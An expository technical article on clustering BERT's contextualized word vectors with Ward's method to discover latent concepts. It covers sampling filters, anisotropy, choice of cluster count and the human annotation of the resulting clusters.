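# Clustering contextualized word representations to find latent concepts in language models

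## Word vectors in context and what a latent concept is

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The network represents each word as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Current models compute a new vector each time a word appears, so "bark" gets one vector in a sentence about a dog and another in a sentence about a tree. Researchers can collect these vectors from a large text, group those that are close together, and interpret each group as a category that the network formed during training. They call these groups latent concepts.

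The method is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which categories to look for. Its weakness is that a clustering algorithm will group any set of vectors, so a group may reflect the algorithm as much as the network. Judging either point requires knowing what the vectors are and how the network produces them.

### One vector per word type

A word type is the word as a dictionary lists it, and an occurrence is one appearance of it in a text. Older systems gave each word type a single vector, now called a static embedding. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained two simple networks to produce these vectors. One predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, predicts the neighbouring words from the word itself. Neither network receives any information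 about meaning or grammar, yet words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. For example, the vector for "France" is close to the vector for "Italy".

Pairs of words related in the same way also have similar differences between their vectors. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the vector for "small" gives a vector whose closest word is "smallest". On a test of about 19,500 such analogies, skip-gram vectors of 640 numbers gave exactly the right word for 55% of the semantic questions (capitals, currencies, family relations) and 59% of the grammatical ones (plurals, past tenses, comparatives). Mikolov and colleagues' observation that words have "multiple degrees of similarity" matters more for clustering. A noun may resemble one set of words in its ending and another in its meaning, and a single vector can represent both resemblances.

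But a static embedding gives each word one vector for all its senses, so a dog's bark and a tree's bark have the same vector. Static vectors also miss word order and fixed phrases. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of "Air Canada", whose meaning does not follow from the vectors for "Air" and "Canada".

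### How a transformer computes a vector for each occurrence

The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, removes the limit of one vector per word type. Most of the early clustering work used BERT, a transformer from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

BERT first cuts a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones into shorter pieces, called subwords. In an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), "the service focuses on lossless audio", BERT splits only "lossless", into "loss" and "less", and marks the second piece to show that it continues a word.

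Next the model looks up a learned vector for each token and adds two more, one for the token's position and one for the sentence it belongs to (BERT can take two sentences at a time). This is layer 0, or the embedding layer. It doesn't yet use any information from the neighbouring words, so "bark" has the same vector everywhere apart from those two additions.

The standard version of BERT then passes the whole sequence through 12 further layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism computes weights for every pair of tokens and uses them to mix information from the other tokens into each token's vector. Each layer outputs a new vector of 768 numbers for every token, which the next layer takes as input. One occurrence of "bark" therefore has thirteen vectors, counting the one that enters the first layer, and anyone who clusters them has to say which layer they come from.

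A contextualized representation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for one occurrence of a word in its sentence. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) average the subword vectors when a word consists of several subwords, so that each word has a single vector. Later clustering studies do the same.

Two occurrences of a word can get different vectors because attention mixes in information from the words around them. BERT attends to words on both sides, since its main training task is to recover hidden tokens from the words before and after them, while GPT models attend only to the left. BERT can therefore give "bark" different vectors in "The bark of the dog" and "The bark of the oak". In a GPT model the two vectors are identical at every layer, because the text up to "bark" is the same.

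### How far context moves a vector

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the effect of context in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an earlier model built on recurrent networks. Suppose a word $w$ has $n$ occurrences, with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ at layer $\ell$. Its self-similarity is the average cosine between pairs of them:

$$\text{SelfSim}_\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n^2 - n} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(v_j, v_k)$$

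A self-similarity of 1 means that context makes no difference. The raw value is misleading because the vectors in these models lie in a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, even two random words have a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine similarity between random words. With that correction, self-similarity falls towards the upper layers in all three models, so vectors in higher layers depend more on the sentence.

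Ethayarajh concludes that the models do not simply pick from a short list of sense vectors for each word. The best evidence is that words such as "the", "of" and "to", which have hardly any senses, vary more across contexts than almost all others. On average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextualized representations. At least some cluster boundaries must therefore cut through more or less continuous variation, which is a problem for the view that clusters are natural kinds.

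For other words, there are visible gaps between groups of vectors. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, built a tool that retrieves 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plots BERT's vectors for it in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the vectors' positions also varied gradually with the number of people dying.

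They also shifted the vectors deliberately, by taking 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses and joining each pair with "and". The pairs came from a corpus with labelled word senses. In one pair, for example, a man "went to London" in one sentence and "went prone on his stomach" in the other. In the final layer, the word's vector was closer to the average vector for the wrong sense in 8.23% of cases, compared with 2.43% when the sentences were separate. Attention evidently draws on nearby words whether or not they are relevant, and this alone can put an occurrence of a word in an odd cluster.

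### Probing, and the trouble with fixed categories

Before clustering, researchers usually used probing classifiers to find out what such vectors contain. Belinkov (2021) describes the method in *Probing Classifiers*. The researcher freezes a model $f$, takes its vectors $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and trains a separate classifier $g$ to predict some property $z$ from them, such as each word's part of speech. If $g$ predicts $z$ accurately, the vectors contain information about $z$.

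A probe can score well because it has memorized which words take which label. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. Non-linear probes tend to have high accuracy but a small difference between the two. Probes may also find information that the model doesn't use, and so may clustering. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors and found that the model's own performance did not necessarily drop much, even when probing accuracy for the property had been high.

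Probing also requires researchers to choose $z$ before the experiment and to have text that people have already labelled for it, a limitation that pushed them towards unsupervised grouping. Such text is often in English and covers a few standard properties. A probe for part of speech can show that nouns and verbs are separable in the vectors, but it can't reveal that the network also divides the nouns in a way no grammarian has described.

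Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, relaxed this requirement without dropping it. Their classifier learns from a yes/no question only, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but has to reach its answer through $N = 32$ unnamed subclasses:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of the phrase, each row $W_i$ produces a score for one subclass, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Training raises the total for real entities, but any row can supply it. After training, each phrase belongs to the subclass with the highest score. Trained this way alone, the classifier uses few subclasses, so the training objective has two extra terms. One spreads the phrases over many subclasses, and the other assigns each phrase firmly to one. For named entities in BERT, these terms raised the effective number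 of subclasses from about 3 to 7.

The classifier was trained without labels for persons or dates, yet one subclass structure drawn from ELMo matched the human label "person" with a score of 0.81 out of 1 (BERT reached 0.48), and one from BERT matched "date" with 0.70 (ELMo reached 0.38). In both models, numbers up to about seven were grouped with ordinals and apart from larger numbers, a division that the human labels do not contain. Because the classifier was not given the human categories, a close match is strong evidence that the representations encode them. Michael and colleagues note that their test can miss structure that is there, so a low score is only weak evidence that a category is absent.

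They chose this half-supervised method because they distrusted plain clustering. They argue that clusters of raw vectors follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, and so tend to reflect word form or word sense and hide anything subtler. Dalvi and colleagues used plain clustering anyway, arguing that a supervised task affects which concepts come out and that the result may not fully reflect the raw vectors. Both objections are right, because the distinctions that appear depend on the experimenter's question when there is a task and on variance when there isn't.

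### The definition of a latent concept

Mikolov et al. and Coenen et al. found that words group together in the vector space by syntactic and semantic relations. Building on this, Dalvi et al. hypothesize that these groupings are what the model has learned about language. To find them, they cluster BERT's contextualized representations with Ward's method, which builds clusters from the bottom up and keeps the variance within them low.

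A concept here is, loosely, a group of words made meaningful by a linguistic relation between them. The relation can be lexical (words that begin with "anti"), morphological (first-person singular verbs), syntactic (words that occur in a certain position in the sentence) or semantic (names of ice-hockey teams).

In the strict sense, a cluster counts as a latent concept only once human annotators recognize what its members have in common. If annotators cannot, Dalvi and colleagues call the cluster uninterpretable, though they allow that BERT may have learned a relation that people cannot understand. The same six researchers dropped this condition in a second paper, *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022), which defines an "encoded concept" simply as a cluster of contextualized representations. Recent work mostly follows this broader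 usage. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to models of program code, and in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) a latent concept is a group's average vector together with the tokens in the group.

Under the narrow definition, latent concepts must make sense to people. The broad definition leaves this to be tested, so it is better for studying how far clusters reflect the model itself.

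### Two meanings of "multi-faceted"

The literature applies the word "multi-faceted" both to words and to clusters, usually without marking the difference.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) uses clusters of word occurrences to explain single predictions. One example is "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Its occurrences fall into several clusters, and the other members of an occurrence's cluster indicate which aspect, or facet, of the word it shows. Facets include dictionary senses, grammatical roles and word forms. Yu and colleagues also hypothesize that the cluster reveals the facet the model uses when it makes a prediction. A vector's position alone cannot establish this, because it is a claim about the model's computation.

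In the other usage, a single cluster is multi-faceted because its members share several properties. Dalvi and colleagues describe a cluster of country names that start with a capital letter, which gets both a lexical label for the capital and a semantic label for the reference to a country. Another of their clusters contains first names of German football players, all at the start of a sentence, and gets four labels: German origin, football, first name and first word. Words in a cluster can also be related in meaning but differ in part of speech. Yu and colleagues found a cluster that mixes nouns such as "Sweden" with adjectives such as "Swedish".

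A word can show several facets without any cluster having several shared properties, and the reverse is also possible. For example, all occurrences of "Sweden" might sit in one cluster of capitalized country names. The word then shows a single facet, but the cluster has two shared properties. The vector for an occurrence encodes spelling, grammar and meaning, but the algorithm puts each occurrence in exactly one cluster. Country names are nearly always capitalized in English, so an observer cannot tell from the cluster alone which property caused the algorithm to group its members.

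## From a corpus to clusters: collecting the vectors and Ward's method

Most later work on latent concepts follows the procedure that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT. They passed a sample of news text through the network, kept the vectors of some of the words, and merged those vectors step by step into 1,000 clusters per layer. The choices made at each stage affect which clusters can appear.

### Choosing a text

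Dalvi and colleagues randomly sampled 250,000 sentences, or about 5 million tokens, from a public collection of 2018 English news containing 359 million tokens. A token here is a word or punctuation mark, before BERT splits words into subwords.

BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, not on the news text. The vectors still come from BERT's trained weights, so a grouping among them is evidence about BERT. But a category can form a cluster only if the sample contains enough words that belong to it. The clusters of ice-hockey teams and football players formed partly because the news text includes sports coverage. A sample of medical or legal text would give different clusters from the same network.

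Researchers who study a fine-tuned model usually cluster the text it was fine-tuned on. Yu and colleagues do this to explain a prediction by what the model learned from its training examples. However, they prompted one of their models, Meta's Llama-2, without fine-tuning it on these tasks. For that model the "training data" is a convenient sample of text, so the clusters can't show what it learned from those examples. Yu and colleagues also report that with fewer than 1,000 training instances the clusters become sparse and no longer form clear concepts.

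### Which words stay in the sample

Ward's method needs so much memory that Dalvi and colleagues could keep only about 210,000 of the 5 million tokens, or 4%. They discarded three kinds of words.

They dropped words that occur only once in the sample. This doesn't affect the study of facets, because a word that occurs once can't fall into two clusters. But names, technical terms and misspellings often occur only once, and dropping them means we can't see where BERT places them.

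They also dropped closed-class words, which belong to small grammatical classes that rarely gain new members, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of these words vary most with context. Removing them saves a lot of space, since they make up a large part of English text, but the clusters then can't show whether BERT separates, for example, the "to" of "to London" from the "to" of "to leave".

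The last filter is by word frequency, and the published descriptions of it conflict. Dalvi and colleagues write that they discarded tokens "with a frequency higher than 10". Taken literally, this rule keeps only words that occur between two and ten times. Sajjad and colleagues, the same six researchers, drew a sample of the same size from the same news collection but describe almost the opposite rule. They dropped words with fewer than 10 occurrences and kept at most 10 occurrences of each remaining word, which left 25,000 word types with 10 occurrences each.

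It is unlikely that the first paper also used a cap and described it loosely, because a cap of 10 would have produced too many tokens. The 25,000 frequent word types alone would have supplied about 250,000, more than the 210,000 in the whole set. Words with two to nine occurrences would have added more, and excluding closed-class words would have removed only a few thousand. Sajjad and colleagues also tried a second sample of words that occur 2 to 10 times, and noticed that it contained many proper nouns. The cluster labels in the first paper likewise include many names of people and places.

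The literal reading seems more likely but isn't certain, because there is some evidence against it. Removing every word that occurs more than ten times would make a separate rule against "the" and "of" nearly redundant. Also, one cluster is labeled "months of year", and the names of months are not rare in news, though the cluster could consist of abbreviations or unusual spellings.

The difference matters a lot for ambiguous words. The literal rule leaves no common words in the sample. It would exclude "Trump", for example, because the surname must have occurred far more than ten times in 5 million words of news from 2018. Common words also tend to have more senses than rare ones, so the literal rule would remove many of the words for which facets are most interesting. The other rule keeps these words and removes the rare ones.

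Later papers make the original study's settings less clear. Yu and colleagues drop words with fewer than 5 occurrences and pick 20 random occurrences of each remaining word. They call these settings in line with the original study, but that study's data section contains neither number. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) tested a filter that removes words with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 occurrences, which they also describe as similar to the original one.

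| Study | Text | Words removed | Occurrences kept per word | Clusters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | 2018 news | closed-class words; words with 1 or more than 10 occurrences | 2 to 10, read literally | 1,000 |
| Sajjad and colleagues | 2018 news | words with fewer than 10 occurrences | 10 | 1,000 (600 as a check) |
| Yu and colleagues | training text of four tasks | words with fewer than 5 occurrences | up to 20 | 400 or 600 |
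| Hawasly and colleagues, filtered run | part-of-speech training text | words with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 occurrences | 5 to 1,000 | 600 |

The choice of rule seems to make little difference for some questions. Sajjad and colleagues compared their two samples and found largely the same trends in which layers match which linguistic categories. Their comparison doesn't cover the number of clusters a single word falls into, which depends directly on how many of its occurrences are in the sample.

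### What a cap on occurrences can miss

A cap has a clear benefit. Without it, the most common words would supply most of the vectors, and the clusters would mainly describe those words. The price is that uncommon uses of a word may drop out. If a facet accounts for a share $p$ of a word's occurrences, a random sample of $n$ occurrences misses it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A random sample of 10 occurrences of a word has a 60% chance of missing a facet that makes up 5% of the word's uses, and a sample of 20 has a 36% chance. If the facet makes up only 1% of uses, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of missing it.

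Yu and colleagues justify their cap of 20 occurrences per word by assuming that a word has at most 20 facets. Their results can't test this assumption, because 20 vectors can't fall into more than 20 clusters. Even if a word had exactly 20 facets, all equally common, a random sample of 20 occurrences would contain only about 13 of them on average. They say that the cap works well in practice and covers all facets of most words. That is plausible, since most words have only a few common uses, but the number of facets found in such a sample is a lower limit.

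### From sentences to vectors

BERT processes the complete sentences, and the filters only determine which output vectors are clustered. The word "the" therefore still affects the vectors of its neighbours, even though it never appears in a cluster.

Averaging a word's subword vectors can make unrelated words look similar. Suppose two words each consist of two pieces and share one of them. At the embedding layer, half of each average comes from nearly the same vector, whatever the words mean. The effect weakens in higher layers, because the shared piece's vector takes on information from its context.

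The researchers cluster each layer separately, so the method doesn't match clusters in layer 3 to clusters in layer 4. To determine whether a concept persists from one layer to the next, they have to compare the words in the two layers' clusters afterwards.

### How Ward's method merges vectors

Ward's method is a form of agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each vector starts as its own cluster. The algorithm then merges clusters two at a time until $K$ remain, where the researcher chooses $K$.

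To decide which two to merge, the method measures how spread out a cluster is. Let $\mu_A$ be the centroid of cluster $A$, the average of its vectors. The spread of $A$ is the sum of squared distances from its members to the centroid:

$$W(A) = \sum_{x \in A} \lVert x - \mu_A \rVert^2$$

Merging $A$ and $B$ increases the total spread, because their members now have to share one centroid. The cost of a merge is this increase:

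$$\Delta(A,B) = W(A \cup B) - W(A) - W(B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of vectors in $A$. The right-hand side follows from the position of the new centroid, which lies on the line between the two old ones, closer to that of the larger cluster. If $d$ is the distance between the old centroids, then $\mu_A$ is $d\,|B|/(|A|+|B|)$ away from the new one. Measuring the spread of $A$ around the new centroid instead of $\mu_A$ adds $|A|$ times the square of that distance. Adding the corresponding term for $B$ gives the formula.

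At each step the algorithm merges the pair with the lowest cost. An invented example with six occurrences of "trump" shows how this works. Real vectors have 768 numbers, but two are enough here:

- verb: (0, 0) and (1, 0)
- surname: (6, 0) and (7, 0)
- building: (6, 4) and (7, 4)

The two verb occurrences are at distance 1, so merging them increases the within-cluster sum of squares by $\frac{1 \cdot 1}{2} \cdot 1 = 0.5$. The same holds for the two surnames and the two buildings. After these three merges, the centroids are (0.5, 0) for the verb, (6.5, 0) for the surname and (6.5, 4) for the building. Merging surname and building adds $\frac{2 \cdot 2}{4} \cdot 16 = 16$, while merging verb and surname would add 36 and merging verb and building would add 52. The algorithm therefore merges surname and building into a cluster with centroid (6.5, 2). The last merge adds $\frac{2 \cdot 4}{6} \cdot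 (36 + 4) \approx 53.3$.

| Merge | Cost | Clusters left | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 6 | 0 |
| the two verbs | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| the two surnames | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| the two buildings | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| surname with building | 16 | 2 | 17.5 |
| verb with both names | 53.3 | 1 | 70.8 |

The merges form a tree, and the researcher gets clusters by cutting it at some level. A cut at $K=3$ gives the three facets of "trump", while a cut at $K=2$ separates the verb from the names. Both are reasonable descriptions of the word, at different levels of detail. A cut at $K=4$ splits one of the three pairs. All three pairs merge at the same height in the tree, so which one is split depends on the order of the data.

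In a real sample, "trump" is one of thousands of word types. Occurrences of the verb may well merge with occurrences of "beat" or "outdo" before they merge with any other use of "trump". The number of facets found for a word therefore depends on the other words in the sample as well as on its own vectors.

### What Ward's method favours

The factor $|A||B|/(|A|+|B|)$ makes Ward's method favor absorbing a small cluster over joining two large ones whose centroids are equally far apart. Take surname and building again, with centroids 4 apart. If the sample contains 10 occurrences of each, merging them increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 80. If it contains 19 surnames and one building, the increase is only 15.2, so the rare facet is more easily absorbed into the common one, although the two uses are as far apart as before. A cap on occurrences also works against uncommon facets, because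 they may never enter the sample.

The algorithm also never undoes a merge. At each step it makes the merge that increases total spread the least, which doesn't guarantee the lowest possible total at the end. A vector can end up closer to another cluster's centroid than to its own cluster's. Dalvi and colleagues ran into this when they tried to assign new words to the finished clusters by nearest centroid. The assignments were inaccurate, which they attributed to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes, so they trained a classifier instead.

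Other ways of measuring the distance between clusters, known as linkages, give different trees. Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, so one stray vector can connect two clusters that are otherwise far apart. Suppose the sample contains a seventh, unclear occurrence of "trump" at (3, 0). It is 2 from the nearest verb and 3 from the nearest surname, while the surnames and buildings are 4 apart. Single linkage therefore merges the verbs with the surnames through the stray vector, and at $K=2$ the buildings form the second cluster. Ward's method adds the stray vector to the verbs and then merges the surnames with the buildings, so the cut at $K=2$ still separates the verbs from the names.

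Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of members, one from each cluster. In the example it agrees with Ward's method. But it ignores cluster size, so small, remote groups stay separate for longer, and the result is often a few very large clusters and many tiny ones. This would preserve rare facets, but also a lot of noise. Dalvi and colleagues considered both linkages as a way to save memory but rejected them because each makes its own assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data.

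### How many clusters

Two standard tests are supposed to find a suitable $K$. The elbow method plots the total spread against the number of clusters and looks for a bend, the point after which more clusters hardly reduce the spread. In the example the spread falls from 70.8 to 17.5 to 1.5 and then barely changes, so the bend is at $K=3$. The silhouette method compares, for each vector, the average distance $a$ to the other members of its cluster with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

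$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Values near 1 indicate compact, well-separated clusters. The average for the "trump" example is 0.78 at $K=3$ and 0.64 at $K=2$, so three clusters is also the best choice by this test.

Neither test gave a useful number of clusters for BERT's vectors. Sajjad and colleagues report that the elbow curve kept falling without a bend, while the silhouette score was best at $K=10$. Ten clusters for 25,000 word types are far too coarse for studying individual words. One explanation is that the vectors have no single natural level of grouping, because broad groups contain successively narrower ones and some of the variation is continuous. This fits Ethayarajh's conclusion that a word's vectors do not fall into a fixed set of senses.

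The researchers therefore chose $K$ by looking at the results. Sajjad and colleagues tried values from 200 to 1,600 in steps of 200 and chose 1,000. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the aim was to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five word types. With 210,000 vectors, 1,000 clusters have 210 members on average. Hawasly and colleagues use 600, citing 600 to 1,000 as the range that worked well, and Yu and colleagues go as low as 400 for two of their tasks.

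Very small clusters make the results look better than they are. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only "good" and "great". It counts as a perfect match with the category "adjective" because both words are adjectives, but two words are weak evidence that the model has such a category. Raising $K$ produces more clusters of this kind. They found similar trends across layers with 600 and 1,000 clusters, which supports the trends but doesn't show that any particular boundary between clusters is real.

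The cut at $K=1{,}000$ also applies one threshold to the whole space. The algorithm has made every merge that increases the within-cluster sum of squares by less than a certain amount, and no others. A word with distinct uses gets several clusters only if the vectors for those uses lie far enough apart. The number of facets a word has in a list of clusters is therefore not comparable to the number of senses it has in a dictionary, where an editor can judge each word separately.

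### Why memory limits the sample

The usual programs for Ward's method calculate the distance between every pair of vectors at the start and store all the results. For $N$ vectors there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the number of vectors requires about four times the memory. With 200,000 vectors there are 20 billion pairs. The vectors need only around 0.6 GB, but the distances, at 8 bytes each, take up 160 GB, or 320 GB in a full table that lists each pair twice. Dalvi and colleagues put the total requirement at about 400 GB.

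Hawasly and colleagues measured peak memory use on three datasets. Two of them had about 222,000 vectors each and needed 371 and 376 GB. The third had 245,000 vectors and needed 450 GB. About 10% more vectors used about 20% more memory, as expected from quadratic growth. By the same rule, all 5 million tokens of the news sample would need about 250,000 GB.

Sajjad and colleagues considered shortening the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, but rejected it because it might lose information. It would also have saved little memory, because the table of distances has one entry per pair of vectors, however many numbers each vector contains.

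Ward's method can run without the table, although Hawasly and colleagues describe the table as unavoidable. The increase in the within-cluster sum of squares from a merge depends only on the sizes and centroids of the two clusters. A program can recalculate this increase when needed instead of storing it, so that memory use grows in proportion to $N$. The severe filters of the early studies were therefore partly a consequence of the software. Computing time would still grow at least with the square of $N$, which is a good reason to look for faster methods such as k-means.

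### Uneven vectors and Euclidean distance

Ward's method relies on squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences over all 768 dimensions:

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{768} (u_i - v_i)^2$$

Ward's method treats a difference of 1 as equally important in every dimension. It works well if the dimensions vary by similar amounts, but in transformer models they don't.

This unevenness is called anisotropy, and the narrow cone in which the vectors lie is one form of it. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity between random words would average 0, but in GPT-2 it is already about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8. Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in how these models use context, or at least a by-product of it.

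Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high average cosine similarity between random tokens to a few dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each contributes. In layer 11 of BERT, a single dimension accounts for 88% of the average similarity. They call such dimensions "rogue". When they removed the five largest contributors from each layer, the average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of the four models they tested.

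Removing the five dimensions also weakens the finding that vectors for the same word grow less alike in the upper layers. Timkey and van Schijndel found that, without these dimensions, vectors for the same word remain clearly similar in every layer. The upper layers therefore preserve more of a word's identity than the earlier measurements suggest, which should help in finding stable groups there.

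A narrow cone is not in itself a problem for Ward's method. If every vector has the same large value in one dimension, all cosines are high, but the value cancels out in $u_i - v_i$ and has no effect on Euclidean distance. What matters is how much a dimension varies. For two random vectors, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2,$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of dimension $i$. A dimension with half of the total variance is responsible for half of the average squared distance.

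Rogue dimensions often have a high variance as well as a high average. To measure the effect, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated Euclidean distances between random pairs of tokens, removed the dimension with the highest variance, and calculated them again. The squared correlation $r^2$ between the two sets of distances is the share of the original variation that the remaining dimensions explain. In BERT it is above 0.92 up to layer 9, then falls to 0.76 in layer 10 and 0.43 in layer 11. In layer 12 it is back at 0.99. For GPT-2, removing one dimension changes little, but after the removal of three the value is 0.002 in layer 9 and 0.33 in layer 12. (The figures for the other two models, RoBERTa and XLNet, are identical to those in the paper's table for cosine similarity, probably through a copying error, so they are no guide to Euclidean distance.)

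For BERT, the risk that a single dimension distorts the clusters is therefore mostly in layers 10 and 11. The clusters that Dalvi and colleagues labelled by hand come from layer 12, where a single dimension has little effect. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because a change in the clusters from layer 11 to layer 12 might reflect one dimension losing its influence rather than a change in what the network represents.

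The problem appears in the "trump" example if each vector gets a third number that depends only on the word's position in the sentence, which is 0 for the first occurrence in each pair and 10 for the second. Merging the two verbs now increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 50.5, because they differ by 10 in the new dimension. Merging a surname and a building with the same position value increases it by only 8. At $K=2$, one cluster contains all the occurrences with the value 0 and the other all those with the value 10. Each cluster has one verb, one surname and one building, so the clusters no longer separate the facets.

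Position is a realistic choice because Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, which in BERT normally holds a special start marker. The filters remove nearly all full stops, and the news studies cluster only words, so the damage may be smaller in word clustering. Yu and colleagues keep the start marker of every sentence when they study sentence-level tasks, so their data is more at risk.

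The remedy that worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel is standardization. For each dimension they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

All dimensions then have the same variance. In the three-number example, this is just enough to recover the facets, because Ward's criterion is 2.06 for merging two occurrences of the same facet and at least 2.18 for any wrong merge. On real vectors, standardization improved the agreement between cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity in all models and layers except the early layers of BERT.

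They also set single dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Raw distances can therefore depend heavily on dimensions that the model barely uses, which is a serious objection to reading clusters as the model's own categories. But standardization gives every dimension equal weight, including those that contain mostly noise.

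Word frequency may also distort the clusters. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) plots word vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, and in BERT and XLNet these directions separate frequent words from rare ones. Since Ward's method depends on the directions with the most variance, it may group some words partly because they are about equally common. A sample limited to words that occur two to ten times would contain less of this variation than one that includes both rare and very common words.

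Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues nevertheless clustered the raw vectors. Sajjad and colleagues wanted to stay true to the original space, while Dalvi and colleagues left an analysis of principal components to future work. Leaving the vectors unchanged weights each dimension by its variance, and the experiments on rogue dimensions show that variance can be a poor guide to what a model uses.

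## What the clusters contain: labelling by people and by language models

Ward's method produces 1,000 unlabelled clusters of word occurrences per layer. Dalvi and colleagues asked people to read the clusters to find out what they contain. Because reading them is slow, they limited this work to 279 clusters drawn at random from BERT's last layer.

### The annotation study

Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, and could read the sentences the words came from. They first answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" when asked whether the cluster was meaningful (whether its words were similar in meaning, syntax or form). If they answered yes, they named it. If the clustering program had identified a sibling, the neighbouring cluster in the tree of merges, they also judged whether the two would form a meaningful group together. For example, American rock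 bands and British rock bands combine into rock bands. A consolidation step settled any disagreements.

*ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) describes annotation software that had a built-in Google search for unfamiliar words and suggested labels by automatically matching clusters to standard linguistic categories. If the annotators of the BERT clusters saw these suggestions, their labels are not fully independent of predefined categories. *ConceptX* also reports six linguists, while the original paper reports three annotators. Perhaps three of the six read each cluster.

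The annotators found 243 of the 279 clusters meaningful (87.1%). Allowing for sampling error, the share among all 1,000 clusters is probably between 84% and 90%. Of the 187 clusters that had a sibling to compare, 142 (75.9%) also made sense when combined with it. This fits the view that 1,000 clusters is only one of several reasonable levels of detail. But it was easy to answer yes to the question about combined clusters, because any two meaningful clusters can be given a joint label. Alam and colleagues give the example of Hindu names and Muslim names, which combine into "Hindu-Muslim names".

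Dalvi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of matching answers and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. For the first question, $P_o$ is 0.917. Two raters who each say yes to a random 87.1% of clusters would agree on 77.5% of them, which is why 92% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.6. This still counts as "substantial" on the usual scale. However, the values overstate agreement because they compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, which depends in part on that annotator's own answer, rather than with the other annotators.

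A bigger gap is that Dalvi and colleagues report no control. People are good at finding something in common among words, and we don't know how often these annotators would have accepted a group with no real unity. Suppose they accept every meaningful cluster and also a share $f$ of the meaningless ones. The true share of meaningful clusters is then

$$m = \frac{0.871 - f}{1 - f}.$$

If $f$ is 20%, $m$ is 84%, and if $f$ is 50%, $m$ is 74%. Most of the clusters would be meaningful in either case, so the main finding is fairly robust, but the exact figure depends on $f$.

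### Why most labels are semantic

The annotators wrote each label as a path from general to specific, such as "semantic:entertainment:sport:ice_hockey", and gave a cluster several labels if its words shared several properties. They started with an empty list of labels, and in later rounds they saw the labels from earlier rounds. They produced 174 different labels (183 according to an appendix): 152 semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological and one syntactic (for words at the start of a sentence).

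Almost nine tenths of the labels are semantic, but this overstates how much of BERT's last layer is about meaning. An annotator can divide a semantic category repeatedly, from origin to Europe to Germany, while "hyphenated" has no obvious subtypes. The semantic share is lower when counting clusters instead of labels. *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?* (Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi, 2023) classifies 68.4% of the clusters as semantic, 16.7% as lexical, 3.0% as morphological, 2.2% as syntactic and 9.7% as uninterpretable.

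Annotators also had instructions to consider semantics first, then syntax, then anything else, which favoured labels based on meaning. The example answer for a group of two-digit numbers was "semantic:number", although having two digits is a matter of form. The sample also contained no articles, prepositions or pronouns, the words most likely to form grammatical groups.

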